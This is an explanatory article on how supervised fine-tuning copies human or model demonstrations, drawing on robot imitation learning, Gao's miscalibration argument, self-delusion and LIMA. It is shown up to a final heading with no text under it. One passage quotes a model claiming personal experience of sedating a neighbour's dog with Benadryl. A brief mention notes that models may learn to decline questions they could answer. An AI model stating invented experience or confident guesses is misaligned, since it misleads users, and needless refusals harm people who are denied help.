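# When Human-Written Demonstrations Teach Language Models the Wrong Lessons

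## Training on human-written answers and the problem of a teacher unlike the learner

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's weights on a very large body of text, most of it written by people, so that the network predicts each token from the tokens before it. A pretrained model continues text fluently but doesn't reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may produce more questions, as if continuing a list of exam exercises. The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect demonstrations, each a prompt paired with a response, and train the model further to make the demonstrated responses more probable.

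The demonstrator is whoever produced the demonstrations, and the learner is the model trained on them. The two can differ greatly. A hired writer answering a medical question can open a reference work, remember a patient and work out a dose on paper, while the model has only the prompt and its weights. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to produce the writer's answer anyway. Roboticists had a similar problem decades ago when they tried to teach robots by showing them human movements, and they call it the correspondence problem. Researchers disagree about how much harm this mismatch does in language models. The suspected effects include guessing, misplaced confidence and the loss of earlier knowledge.

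### The loss, and why SFT is behaviour cloning

Write *x* for the prompt, *y* for a demonstrated response of *T* tokens, and π_θ for the model with weights θ. A language model generates text one token at a time. The probability of the whole response is therefore a product over its tokens, and the derivation in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) obtains the SFT loss by taking the negative logarithm of that product:

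$$\text{SFT loss} = -\Big[\ln \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \ln \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \ln \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})\Big]$$

Here *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>T</sub> are the demonstrated tokens in order, and each term is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to one token, given the prompt and the demonstrated tokens before it. Training changes θ in small steps that lower the loss across the dataset. Pretraining uses the same formula, but according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), SFT computes it only on the response tokens and uses the prompt as context.

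Suppose a prompt asks when a certain bridge opened, the demonstrator writes "It opened in 1931", and the model gives the four words, each treated as one token, probabilities of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.01. With natural logarithms, the total loss is about 5, and the year accounts for more than nine tenths of it, so training pushes hardest on the token the model could not predict. The loss is the same whether the demonstrator remembered the year, looked it up or guessed. It also gives no credit for a different sentence with the same year in it.

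Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning that trains a system on an expert's behaviour. Its simplest method, behaviour cloning, fits a model that predicts the expert's action from the situation. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, count ALVINN, a Carnegie Mellon project of the 1980s, among its early successes. ALVINN used a network with five hidden units that learned to map camera images to driving actions. SFT has the same structure, with the prompt plus the response so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, define behaviour cloning as minimizing the learner's expected loss on responses drawn from the expert, for any choice of loss function. When the loss is the negative log-probability, this is exactly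 SFT. Text is a simpler setting than driving because each new state is just the old one with a token added, although small errors may still grow over a long output.

SFT data are usually off-policy, meaning that the text comes from a source other than the model being trained. On-policy data are sampled from that model. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of SFT, because the model always continues the demonstrator's words during training but has to continue its own in use, where behaviour that looked robust in training may prove brittle. Reinforcement learning works mostly on on-policy data. The model generates responses, a rule or judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. To keep the model from drifting too far, developers can add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference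 model, often the same model before the current stage of training.

### The correspondence problem

Copying a movement seems simple when two bodies are alike, because one person's left arm corresponds to another's. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn point out in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning* that no one-to-one mapping of actions exists when the bodies have different numbers of joints, though a useful mapping can be partial or many-to-one. In one of their examples, dolphins imitating human trainers wiggled their pectoral fins to match waving forearms and raised their tails to match raised legs. In their statement of the problem, an imitator watches a demonstrator pass through a series of subgoals, then must find actions for its own body that lead from a corresponding start through corresponding subgoals.

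Nehaniv and Dautenhahn define a correspondence between two agents mathematically. It consists of a relation between the agents' states and a relation between their action sequences, such that corresponding actions taken from corresponding states lead to corresponding states. Many correspondences may meet this condition, so an imitator also needs an error measure to rank its attempts, and the choice of measure determines the kind of imitation that results. A measure that counts only movements produces mimicry, while one that counts only the final state allows any route to it. In simulations with Aris Alissandrakis, they used agents that moved like chess pieces. A knight or a bishop can only approximate a queen's three-move zig-zag, and its best approximation depends on whether the measure scores the path or the end result.

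Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to copy the demonstrator's actions rather than to achieve the same results, because its loss depends only on how probable the model makes the demonstrated tokens.

Argall, Chernova and colleagues (2009), in *A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration*, distinguished two steps at which a demonstration can lose value on its way to the learner, the record mapping and the embodiment mapping. According to *Experimental and causal view on information integration in autonomous agents* (2016), the record mapping concerns which aspects of the teacher's performance enter the dataset, and the embodiment mapping concerns whether the learner can carry out the recorded actions directly and get similar observations, or whether someone must transform the actions first. A video of a cook's hands causes problems at both steps for a robot with a gripper, because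 it leaves out the force of the grip and shows fingers that the robot does not have.

Roboticists can avoid part of the trouble by demonstrating through the robot. Chernova and Thomaz's *Robot Learning From Human Teachers* describes teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot while its sensors record, and kinesthetic teaching, in which a person moves its passive joints by hand. Every recorded action is then one the robot can perform. But the person still sees the room with human eyes, and Osa and colleagues warn that a hand-guided grasp may be a poor one if the teacher cannot see what the robot observes.

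### Four ways in which the teacher can differ

The mismatch has the clearest consequences when the demonstrator can observe something the learner cannot. Osa and colleagues describe a person who moves around an obstacle that the robot does not detect. The robot learns the detour and performs it even when there is no obstacle. This is a predictable result of behaviour cloning. If an obstacle was present in half of the demonstrations, the robot's observations don't distinguish the two halves, so the prediction with the lowest loss is a detour half of the time, whether or not an obstacle is present. Similarly, a writer might answer a question about last night's election with a news page open, but a language model's dataset keeps only the question and the answer. The model can learn from this pair that such questions call for a definite result. Researchers call the resulting loss in performance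 the imitation gap and have analysed it formally.

Demonstrators also differ from learners in what they know. Calinon's *Learning from Demonstration (Programming by Demonstration)* notes that dropping a bouillon cube into a pot requires less precision than dropping a sugar cube into a cup. A cook knows this, but a robot that has only a recorded trajectory cannot tell which deviations would matter. Similarly, an engineer with thirty years' experience might describe an obscure pump that is not in the model's parametric knowledge (the facts it can produce from its weights, without looking anything up). This is harder to fix than the election case, where a developer could paste the news page into the prompt, because the engineer is writing from memory and there is no document to paste.

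The demonstrator and the learner can also differ in what they are able to do. In *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, a survey of current robot models, Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) note that changing the number of fingers on a hand can change which grasp succeeds in lifting a cup. *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms* (2020) concludes that behaviour cloning fails unless the demonstrator and the learner have similar bodies.

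Zhang and colleagues tested a language-model version of this problem on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. They improved a small Llama model by reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned the original model on solutions from either the improved Llama or DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model that solves over 95% of the problems. The learner matched the improved Llama when trained on its solutions. When trained on DeepSeek's solutions, it fell well short of DeepSeek's performance and lost more of its earlier abilities. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a learner too limited to represent the stronger model's behaviour. That is plausible, but the two demonstrators presumably differed in style as well as skill, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these differences.

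A teacher and a learner can also differ in style, because a learner may know everything a task requires and still approach it differently. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn ask whether someone imitating a demonstrator who opens a container to get the chocolate inside must unwrap the paper without tearing it, or only get the container open. *RASFT* (2026), which proposes a modified form of SFT for reasoning problems, starts from the same observation about text. An expert's solution is only one possible path, and the model has its own distribution over paths. A model that would correctly solve a quadratic equation by factoring still incurs a loss on every unexpected token of a demonstration that completes the square.

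### Where the comparison with robots is weak

A language model has no body, which removes much of the original problem. Domae and colleagues observe that two robots can receive the same displacement command and behave differently because their grippers or bases differ. *Any2Act* (2026) converts human videos into the robot's own camera views and action space, but this introduces errors in tracking the hands and transferring their motion. Text needs no such conversion, because a token is the same whether a person typed it or a model sampled it. In the terms of Argall and colleagues, the actions in a written demonstration pass through the embodiment mapping unchanged. Most of the damage happens in the record, which keeps the answer but omits the page the writer had open, what they remembered and their rough work.

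The second weakness of the analogy with robots is that the model has already learned from human writing before SFT begins. Its pretraining text came from a vast number of people, who also looked things up and knew things they did not explain. An encyclopedia article, for example, states a date as flatly as a hired writer does. If bare assertion is a bad lesson, the model has already seen many examples of it. SFT only adds training to make such assertions as its own answers to questions. The analogy therefore works best for differences in information and knowledge between the writer and the model. It is weaker for wording, because the claim that human text is foreign to the model needs separate evidence.

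Pretraining text is no longer entirely human-written. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists synthetic collections for legal tasks, factual recall and moral scenarios alongside 173 billion tokens of new code from GitHub. About 6.7% of the pretraining mixture in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) comes from an NVIDIA collection of SFT-style examples. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes that collection as synthetic, generated by Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. A model pretrained on such data has learned from other models' demonstrations before its fine-tuning starts.

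*It's All Training* (2026) tests an extreme case of this with small models pretrained entirely on synthetic text, which already contains instructions and answer formats. Two otherwise identical 600-million-parameter models, one pretrained on English Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs, could not produce valid multiple-choice answers until they were fine-tuned separately. Even then, they scored 16 to 17 points below the synthetic-text model on multiple-choice tests. The result comes from very small models, and most large ones are still pretrained mainly on human-written text.

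### Who writes fine-tuning data today

Fine-tuning data have moved much further from human authorship. Developers tend to describe these data by subject and origin, so an exact human share is hard to give, but technical reports from 2025 and 2026 show this shift. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the clearest breakdown. About 30% of the SFT tokens are programming sessions generated by an open-source teacher model, and roughly another 45% are similar sessions with written-out reasoning. Mathematics accounts for 3%, and material outside agent tasks for the remaining 22%. The developers generated a large portion of the whole mix in-house as synthetic data.

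*Apriel-1.5-15b-Thinker* (2025) uses the word "annotator" for a model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b, and its dataset contains millions of instruction–response pairs. The developers also tried DeepSeek-R1-0528 as the annotator, found almost no difference, and kept gpt-oss-120b, which was cheaper. *Motif 3* (2026) draws its SFT data mainly from NVIDIA's Nemotron datasets, supplemented by synthetic and other collected data. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes English instruction data taken mostly from open-source repositories and Korean data built in-house by curation and augmentation, but it doesn't identify the original writers.

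People are still involved, but their work has shifted towards setting tasks and judging answers. For part of the long-document training described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), outside vendors wrote the tasks and people wrote the grading rubrics, while an open-weights model produced the responses. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) used 150,000 examples with human labels to train a model that scores responses. The annotators ranked three candidate answers by preference, none of which they had written.

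Cost explains much of the shift. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared the cost of human and synthetic preference comparisons, which are judgements that one of two responses to the same prompt is better. They estimated that a human comparison costs at least $1.30, based on crowdworker costs in an earlier project, and that a synthetic one costs one to two cents. In training for helpfulness, synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget where they tried both. Another language model scored the trained models, which had only seven or eight billion parameters. Writing a demonstration takes longer than making a comparison, so the price gap is probably wider for demonstrations.

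Replacing the human demonstrator with a model changes the mismatch but does not remove it. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was a poor match for the small Llama, although no person wrote either set of solutions. However, a model can leave a far more complete record than a human writer, whose answer seldom comes with the pages the writer had open. Motif 3's developers keep the interaction context across tool calls, so each training sequence contains what the demonstrator had retrieved before it answered.

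## The argument that copying teaches confidence without knowledge

It matters whether a training example includes what the demonstrator had looked up, for a reason the AI researcher Leo Gao gave in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021). People rarely ask about things they already know, so a model trained to copy them rarely asks either, even when it doesn't know what they knew. It still has to fill in the missing information, and the response with the lowest training loss is a guess stated as confidently as the demonstrator stated the fact.

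### A guess stated as an observation

Gao's argument rests on a simple identity. Let *x* be the demonstrator's response and *h* the information that only the demonstrator has. To someone who cannot see *h*, the probability of a response is

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

A copier that fits the demonstrations perfectly samples its responses from *P*(*x*). The same distribution results from picking a value of the missing information *h* at random, according to how common each value is, and then responding as the demonstrator would have after seeing that value. A perfect copier therefore behaves exactly like someone who guesses *h* and then acts as if they had observed it.

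Suppose a phone company charges €5 for an extra gigabyte on its basic plan, which 80% of customers have, and €2 on its premium plan, which the other 20% have. When customers ask the price, an agent sees their plan on a screen and always states the right fee. The company then fine-tunes a model on transcripts that leave out the screen. The requests all look alike, so the model learns to answer "€5" with probability 0.8 and "€2" with probability 0.2, whichever plan the customer has. It quotes the premium fee to a basic customer in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of conversations and the basic fee to a premium customer in another 16%, so it is wrong 32% of the time.

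More transcripts would not help. If *q* is the probability that the model assigns to "€5", its average loss on the fee is −0.8 ln *q* − 0.2 ln(1 − *q*). This is lowest at *q* = 0.8, where it is about 0.50. At *q* = 0.99 the model would be wrong less often, 21% of the time instead of 32%, but its loss would rise to 0.93. Asking "Which plan are you on?" would remove the errors, but no transcript contains the question because the agent never needed to ask it. Any probability the model assigns to the question reduces the probability left for the two demonstrated answers, which raises the loss.

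In one sense this model is well calibrated, since it gives "€5" a probability of 0.8 and that answer is right for 80% of customers. But its written answers are miscalibrated, because a customer who reads "It costs €2" cannot tell that the model gave this answer a probability of only 0.2. A developer could have the model always give its most probable answer, which would lower the error rate to 20%, but then every premium customer would get the wrong fee.

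Gao accepts that putting the plan in the prompt would fix the problem in principle, but considers this impractical in general because so much of the information behind a human response is implicit. The model also gives no warning when a developer forgets to include something, and guesses instead. Gao cites the hallucinations of GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's language models of 2019 and 2020, as evidence that this happens in practice. That evidence is weak because models can make false statements for other reasons, and Gao does not separate the causes.

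### Learners that know more, or calculate worse

The argument also applies when the model knows more than the demonstrator. The model then copies the demonstrator's questions and look-ups, but discards what it finds so that its decision is as poor as the human's. Gao considers this less dangerous, but it wastes effort and can make the model look less knowledgeable than it is. One model can make both errors, asking too little in one field and too much in another.

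The problem can arise even when the demonstrator and the model have the same information. In another of Gao's cases, a person and a model face the same sums, and either can use a calculator for a small penalty. A person who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses it. A model that is worse at arithmetic copies this habit and gets sums wrong, while a model that is better at arithmetic than its demonstrator uses the calculator too often. The record doesn't include how reliably the demonstrator could work out the answer unaided.

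Paul Christiano had earlier described a starker version of this problem, involving ability rather than knowledge. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, a person stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock the pile over just as the person does. Since the person never stacks slowly, the robot imitates the person most closely by failing every time. The SFT loss leads to the same result, because the robot cannot make fast successes more probable, and training can only lower the loss on the demonstrated failures.

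Christiano thought missing inputs were a lesser problem, because the AI could predict the person's behaviour from the inputs it had. Gao's argument is about what happens when that prediction succeeds. The phone company's model predicts the agent as well as possible without seeing the screen, but it is still wrong in a third of conversations.

### Facts missing from the weights

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied similar reasoning to factual knowledge in a lecture at Berkeley on 19 April 2023 (covered in Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*). According to The Decoder, he compared a pretrained model's knowledge to a graph of facts and fine-tuning to learning a function that operates on the graph. If a demonstration gives "Sci-Fi" as the genre of *Star Wars* and the graph already contains this, the model learns to output facts from the graph.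 If a demonstration gives *Solo* as the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the graph does not contain this, the model learns to guess, even though the demonstration is correct. The people who write demonstrations usually cannot avoid this, because they do not know which facts the model has.

Schulman expected the same problem when a model writes the demonstrations. A small model trained on ChatGPT's answers, as in the Alpaca recipe, has fewer facts to draw on than ChatGPT, so he predicted it would learn to hallucinate more. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, added that the small model might learn to decline questions it could have answered if ChatGPT had declined them.

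Unlike Gao's argument, this one must assume that training does more than add the missing fact to the model's knowledge. A customer's plan changes from one conversation to the next, so training could not store it in the weights. The title of the Han Solo film never changes, so training might simply store it. Goldberg, who wrote out Schulman's argument at length, considers both outcomes. If the model only memorizes the new question and answer, the training does little harm but also little good, because developers want behaviour that carries over to new questions. If the behaviour does carry over, the model has learned to make things up. Goldberg limits the argument to questions that the model must answer from its own knowledge, which excludes tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, where the evidence is in the prompt.

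Goldberg writes that the argument "provably holds", which is too strong, because the logic doesn't determine how a model generalizes from a few unfamiliar answers. The model might learn to answer everything, or it might learn some new facts and otherwise stay the same. Readers who commented on his essay raised this objection. One thought the argument would apply if fine-tuning changed only the network's last layers, but saw no reason for it to hold when developers adjust all the weights and so change the stored facts too. A second agreed about adjusting all the weights, but doubted that changing only the last layers would leave the stored facts untouched. A third pointed to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, where models hallucinated less after SFT than the base models did. Experiments that train models on unknown facts have since tested the premise directly. Schulman later argued that reinforcement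 learning is part of the remedy.

### Treating one's own guess as evidence

When a language model guesses, the guess becomes part of the text that it continues, and this creates another error. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, isolated the error in a puzzle with two boxes. One box contains a prize and the other a frog, and the two arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not of what the expert knew beforehand.

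Write θ for the box with the prize and *a* for the box opened. In the records, each box is opened half of the time, so *P*(*a*) = 1/2. Now the model plays, and it picks box 1 at random. If it treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta = 1 \mid a = 1) = \frac{P(a = 1 \mid \theta = 1)\,P(\theta = 1)}{P(a = 1)} = \frac{1 \times \tfrac{1}{2}}{\tfrac{1}{2}} = 1$$

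The predicted probability of a prize is therefore also 1. The same calculation applies to box 2, so the model predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picks, even though it will find the frog half the time.

The mistake is about cause and effect. The prize's location determined the expert's choice, so that choice was evidence of the location. The model's choice was in effect a coin toss and is evidence of nothing. To calculate correctly, the model has to treat its action as an intervention, written do(*a*), which means a choice that does not depend on θ. The probability of each arrangement then stays at 1/2, and

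$$P(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = 1)) = 1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Ortega and colleagues call the error self-delusion. In the phone company's transcripts, a €2 fee appears only when the customer has the premium plan. If the model writes "€2" to a customer on another plan, the most probable continuation is still what the agent told premium customers, perhaps a reminder of their free roaming. The rest of the answer then describes the wrong plan too.

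Repeated choices can make the error worse. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. They modelled an expert who chose the best arm 60% of the time, then had two versions of a copier play twenty rounds without knowing which arm was best. The version that treated its past actions as evidence tended to repeat them, and it settled on a wrong arm in two of its three runs. The version that treated them as interventions was mostly choosing the best arm by the end of each of its three runs. These six short runs only illustrate the argument, and its mathematics does not depend on them.

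The second version also shows that guessing can be a good strategy. Thompson sampling, a respected method of exploration, involves sampling a possible state of the world and acting as if it were true. It works because the outcome of each action corrects the next guess. A model that quotes a fee usually gets no such correction unless the customer objects.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give an example closer to ordinary use. A model is asked who wrote a research paper, is unsure, and happens to write "Maxwell". The name is now in its context and looks as if someone who knew the answer wrote it, so the model repeats and elaborates on it in later sentences. Douglas and colleagues stress that a larger model or more data of the same kind would not help, because even a model that predicts its training data perfectly can make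 this error.

Douglas and colleagues tested a remedy on a simulated padlock with fifteen switches. The correct setting of ten switches was the same in every game, while the other five varied. The synthetic demonstrations showed experts who knew the full code and so never needed a second attempt. The researchers trained a small network on these games and measured its delusion as the divergence between its predictions that the lock would open and the true probabilities. They then fine-tuned it on games it had played itself, with its failures labelled as failures. Its delusion fell from 1.39 to 0.18, while its accuracy at finding the code hardly changed, rising from 16.3% to 17.1%. The network had learned to predict its own failures, but it still had no access to the code.

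Copying can also make a model too cautious. Douglas and colleagues describe a card game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners started with a heart, because few who started with a diamond went on to choose two more. A model trained on these players and conditioned on winning therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would go on to complete the three diamonds if it started with one. It chooses its first card as if a weaker player would choose the rest. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. In noughts and crosses, two rounds of fine-tuning on a model's own games raised its average score when moving first against a random opponent from 0.71 to 0.83,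 counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

Ortega and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, which they call counterfactual teaching. The model takes its own action, the expert then reveals what they would have done in that situation, and training raises the probability of the expert's action. The expert must be present during training, because once the model's action differs from the one in a recorded demonstration, the rest of that demonstration no longer applies. SFT normally uses a fixed set of recorded demonstrations. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered learning the right behaviour from such recordings alone an open problem.

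### Averaging without delusion

Self-delusion is easy to confuse with a simpler failure, which *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with a lighthouse example. An agent stands in the middle of a line of cells, with its goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there, but the student sees only a few cells around it. A sensible student would pick a direction, walk until it could see the end of the line, and turn back if the goal was not there. A student that imitates the teacher instead steps left or right with equal probability until it can see an end. With ten cells on each side and a view of one cell, this random walk takes 81 steps on average before an end is visible, compared with nine steps for walking straight.

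Weihs and colleagues prove that, in general, the best imitator's probabilities for each observation are the average of the teacher's probabilities over all the situations that look the same to the student. The resulting difference between teacher and student is the imitation gap. The wandering student lacks only a way to search, which the teacher never showed it. It makes no false inference, because its steps do not change its prediction of where the goal is.

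Which failure occurs depends on how the demonstrations were collected. If the teacher labels positions reached by random movement, the student wanders, because a step to the left gives no information about where the goal is. If the student instead learns from the teacher's own walks and can remember its previous steps, it learns that a first step to the left is always followed by another. It then chooses a direction at random and walks to the end with complete confidence. If the goal is not there, the student is in a situation that no demonstration covers. SFT data resemble the teacher's own walks, because the model learns each token in the context of the demonstrator's earlier tokens. A fine-tuned model should therefore average over the demonstrators' choices at the first uncertain word, then commit to the one it picks.

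Averaging can be worse than not imitating at all. In another example from Weihs and colleagues, opening a safe door earns 1 point but requires a code that the student would have to learn by trial and error. One of the other doors earns 2 points, and each of the rest loses 2. The teacher knows which door earns 2 points and always opens it, so the student learns to choose at random among all the doors except the safe one. With four doors in total, the student loses two thirds of a point on average.

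### When the argument fails

The argument doesn't apply when the context reveals the hidden variable. If the customer writes "I'm on premium", the model can learn to match fees to plans. Partial clues help too. If the wording of a request makes one plan 99% likely, the copier's error rate falls to 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 2%. Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to be negligible when observations reveal enough about the task and the expert's intentions.

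It also fails when the right action does not depend on the hidden variable. If both plans charged €5, the missing screen would not matter. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, state a condition that covers both cases:

$$a^T \perp o^T \mid o^S$$

Here *a*<sup>T</sup> is the teacher's action, *o*<sup>T</sup> is what the teacher observes and *o*<sup>S</sup> is what the student observes. The condition holds when, given what the student observes, the rest of what the teacher observes doesn't help predict the teacher's action. The imitation gap is then zero, because the student has everything it needs to reproduce the teacher's behaviour. The condition would hold if the phone company's agent had a blank screen. The agent would have to ask each customer about their plan, and the transcripts would teach the model to ask.

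It is unclear how often ordinary fine-tuning data meet this condition. Translations and summaries of supplied texts probably come close to meeting it. Answers that draw on specialist knowledge may fall far short, unless the model learned the same facts in pretraining.

### Remedies from robotics

Mammadov and colleagues measured this gap in four simulated robotics tasks. They trained teachers with privileged information, then had students copy them from more limited observations. The teachers were programs trained by reinforcement learning, not people. In three navigation tasks, the teachers succeeded every time, while students trained by behaviour cloning succeeded 24%, 12% and 28% of the time. When the students received the same information as their teachers, they matched or approached the teachers' performance. Since the training procedure was otherwise the same, this is good evidence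 that missing information caused the failures.

RAIL changes the teacher by training it to act only on a shared representation, which is learned to keep what the teacher's and student's observations have in common. In one task, the agent must reach one of four corners, and only the teacher observes which corner is the target. A network predicting the target corner from the shared representation was right 25.4% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The teacher therefore had to learn to search, and its students succeeded in 98 to 100% of attempts across the three navigation tasks. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) hides the teacher's private information in a similar way. *Racing the Clock* (2026) compares two planning programs as teachers for a robot that searches for objects, one fully informed and one that searches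 room by room under uncertainty.

Retraining a teacher is practical when the teacher is a program. A company could hardly make a human expert forget what they know, though it could hide the agent's screen. ADVISOR, the method of Weihs and colleagues, does not change the teacher. It gives the student a second output trained only to imitate. Where this output closely reproduces the teacher's action, the student learns mainly by imitation, and elsewhere it learns mainly from reward. In a navigation task with realistic images, ADVISOR succeeded 88% of the time, against 77% for imitation alone and 79% for reinforcement learning alone. But reinforcement learning alone did slightly better, at 32% against 30%, when the student had to find a given type of object. ADVISOR also needs a reward signal, which is hard to define for many questions that people ask a language model.

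*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that does not need an observed reward. In its main example, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. The reward is 10 for finding the gold, −100 for meeting the tiger and −1 for listening at the doors. The expert knows where the tiger is and never listens. A copier opens a door at random and averages −45 before discounting for delay, while an agent that listens first gets 9 if listening is fully reliable. The method first uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations. Because the expert never listened, the demonstrations cannot show the penalty for listening, so the designer adds a prior belief about the penalty for exploring. The agent then learns the best behaviour given its uncertainty about both the reward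 and the tiger's location.

The result depends heavily on that prior. If the designer values listening almost as highly as the gold, the agent listens many times before it opens a door, and if the designer values them equally, it never opens one. If the designer values listening too little, the agent behaves much like the copier. In a larger maze, an intermediate value produced about the same behaviour as a hand-written reward. Vuorio and colleagues also gave the method a simulator and specified in advance which actions counted as exploration.

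The phone company would have to make a similar judgement about how bad it is to ask a question. Without asking, the best it can do is quote €5 to everyone and be wrong 20% of the time, so asking is worthwhile if it is less than a fifth as bad as giving a wrong answer. The transcripts don't show how bad asking is, because the agent never had to ask.

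## The case for plain imitation of good answers

The phone company's transcripts are an unusually bad dataset because every answer depends on on-screen information that the model isn't given. Other data may depend far less on hidden information, and there are two serious arguments that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on carefully chosen answers works well. One is that a pretrained model already has most of the abilities it needs, so demonstrations only have to show it how to present them. The other is a recent result in learning theory that removes an old reason to expect copied behaviour to deteriorate over long outputs.

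### A thousand demonstrations

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while later training teaches it which format to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 demonstrations, using the ordinary SFT loss and no reinforcement learning. Members of the public had written 750 of the responses on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. Zhou and colleagues wrote another 200 and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

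From Stack Exchange, they took only highly rated answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters and filtered out any that used the first person or referred to other answers. This filter presumably also removed many answers that relied openly on the writer's own experience or on text the model could not see.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses with those of other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 model-written examples. All of these other models are now obsolete, but the comparison with Alpaca still shows that the number of examples mattered little. In tests on a smaller model, a 16-fold increase in data did not improve ChatGPT's scores for the responses,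 while filtering for quality and style added half a point on a six-point scale.

The best evidence for the hypothesis may be a follow-up experiment on conversation. LIMA's training set contained no dialogues, and the model failed in 15 of 42 turns. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues, it failed in 1 of 46 turns. Thirty examples could hardly have taught the model to converse from nothing, so it probably had much of the ability already.

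However, crowd workers' preferences do not measure factual accuracy, and one of LIMA's published responses shows the mismatch between demonstrator and learner. When asked how to secretly sedate a neighbour's barking dog, the model replied, "I have used Benadryl (diphenhydramine) to quiet dogs before." It had copied the manner of someone with experience it could not have. The superficial alignment hypothesis is consistent with this, because a confident tone is also part of a format.

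### How much information fine-tuning adds

The hypothesis was hard to test because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "format" precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed measuring the length of the shortest program that makes a model good at a task:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

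Here *T* is the task, δ is the target score, θ is the model's weights, and *P*<sub>θ</sub> is a program that can use those weights. The hypothesis is that with a pretrained model available, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one. Nobody can compute the minimum program length, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs that contained compressed prompts, compressed training examples or small sets of extra weights. The shortest of these programs that reaches a given score sets an upper limit on the minimum.

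Some of these programs were tiny. One of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score on the grade-school problems in GSM8K to 72.2%. Without adaptation, Olmo3-32B and the two smaller pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems. The mathematical examples came from MetaMath, which uses GPT-3.5 to extend GSM8K's training set, so this is not a test of human-written solutions. But 545 bytes cannot contain much mathematics, so most of the ability must already have been in the weights.

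The last gains in performance took far more information. SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score. Its developers' post-training raised the best achievable score from 58.4% to 82.8%. That training included GSM8K's training data, which may explain some of the gain.

Critics of the hypothesis had made a similar observation. According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, both Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) found that a few examples often fail to bring a model to its best performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis should claim only that a model can reach *high* performance with few resources. This is reasonable, but they set no threshold for "high" or "few", which makes their version difficult to refute. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*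 (2026) adds that sufficiently good demonstrations may teach a model behaviour it would not have produced on its own, in which case SFT can do more than select a format.

The results are encouraging about the mismatch between writers and models when the task depends on a skill and the prompt contains the necessary information, as in arithmetic or translation. They provide little evidence about questions that depend on a fact missing from the weights. A short program can also be harmful, since an instruction to answer every question confidently would take up far less than 545 bytes.

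### Why small errors might compound

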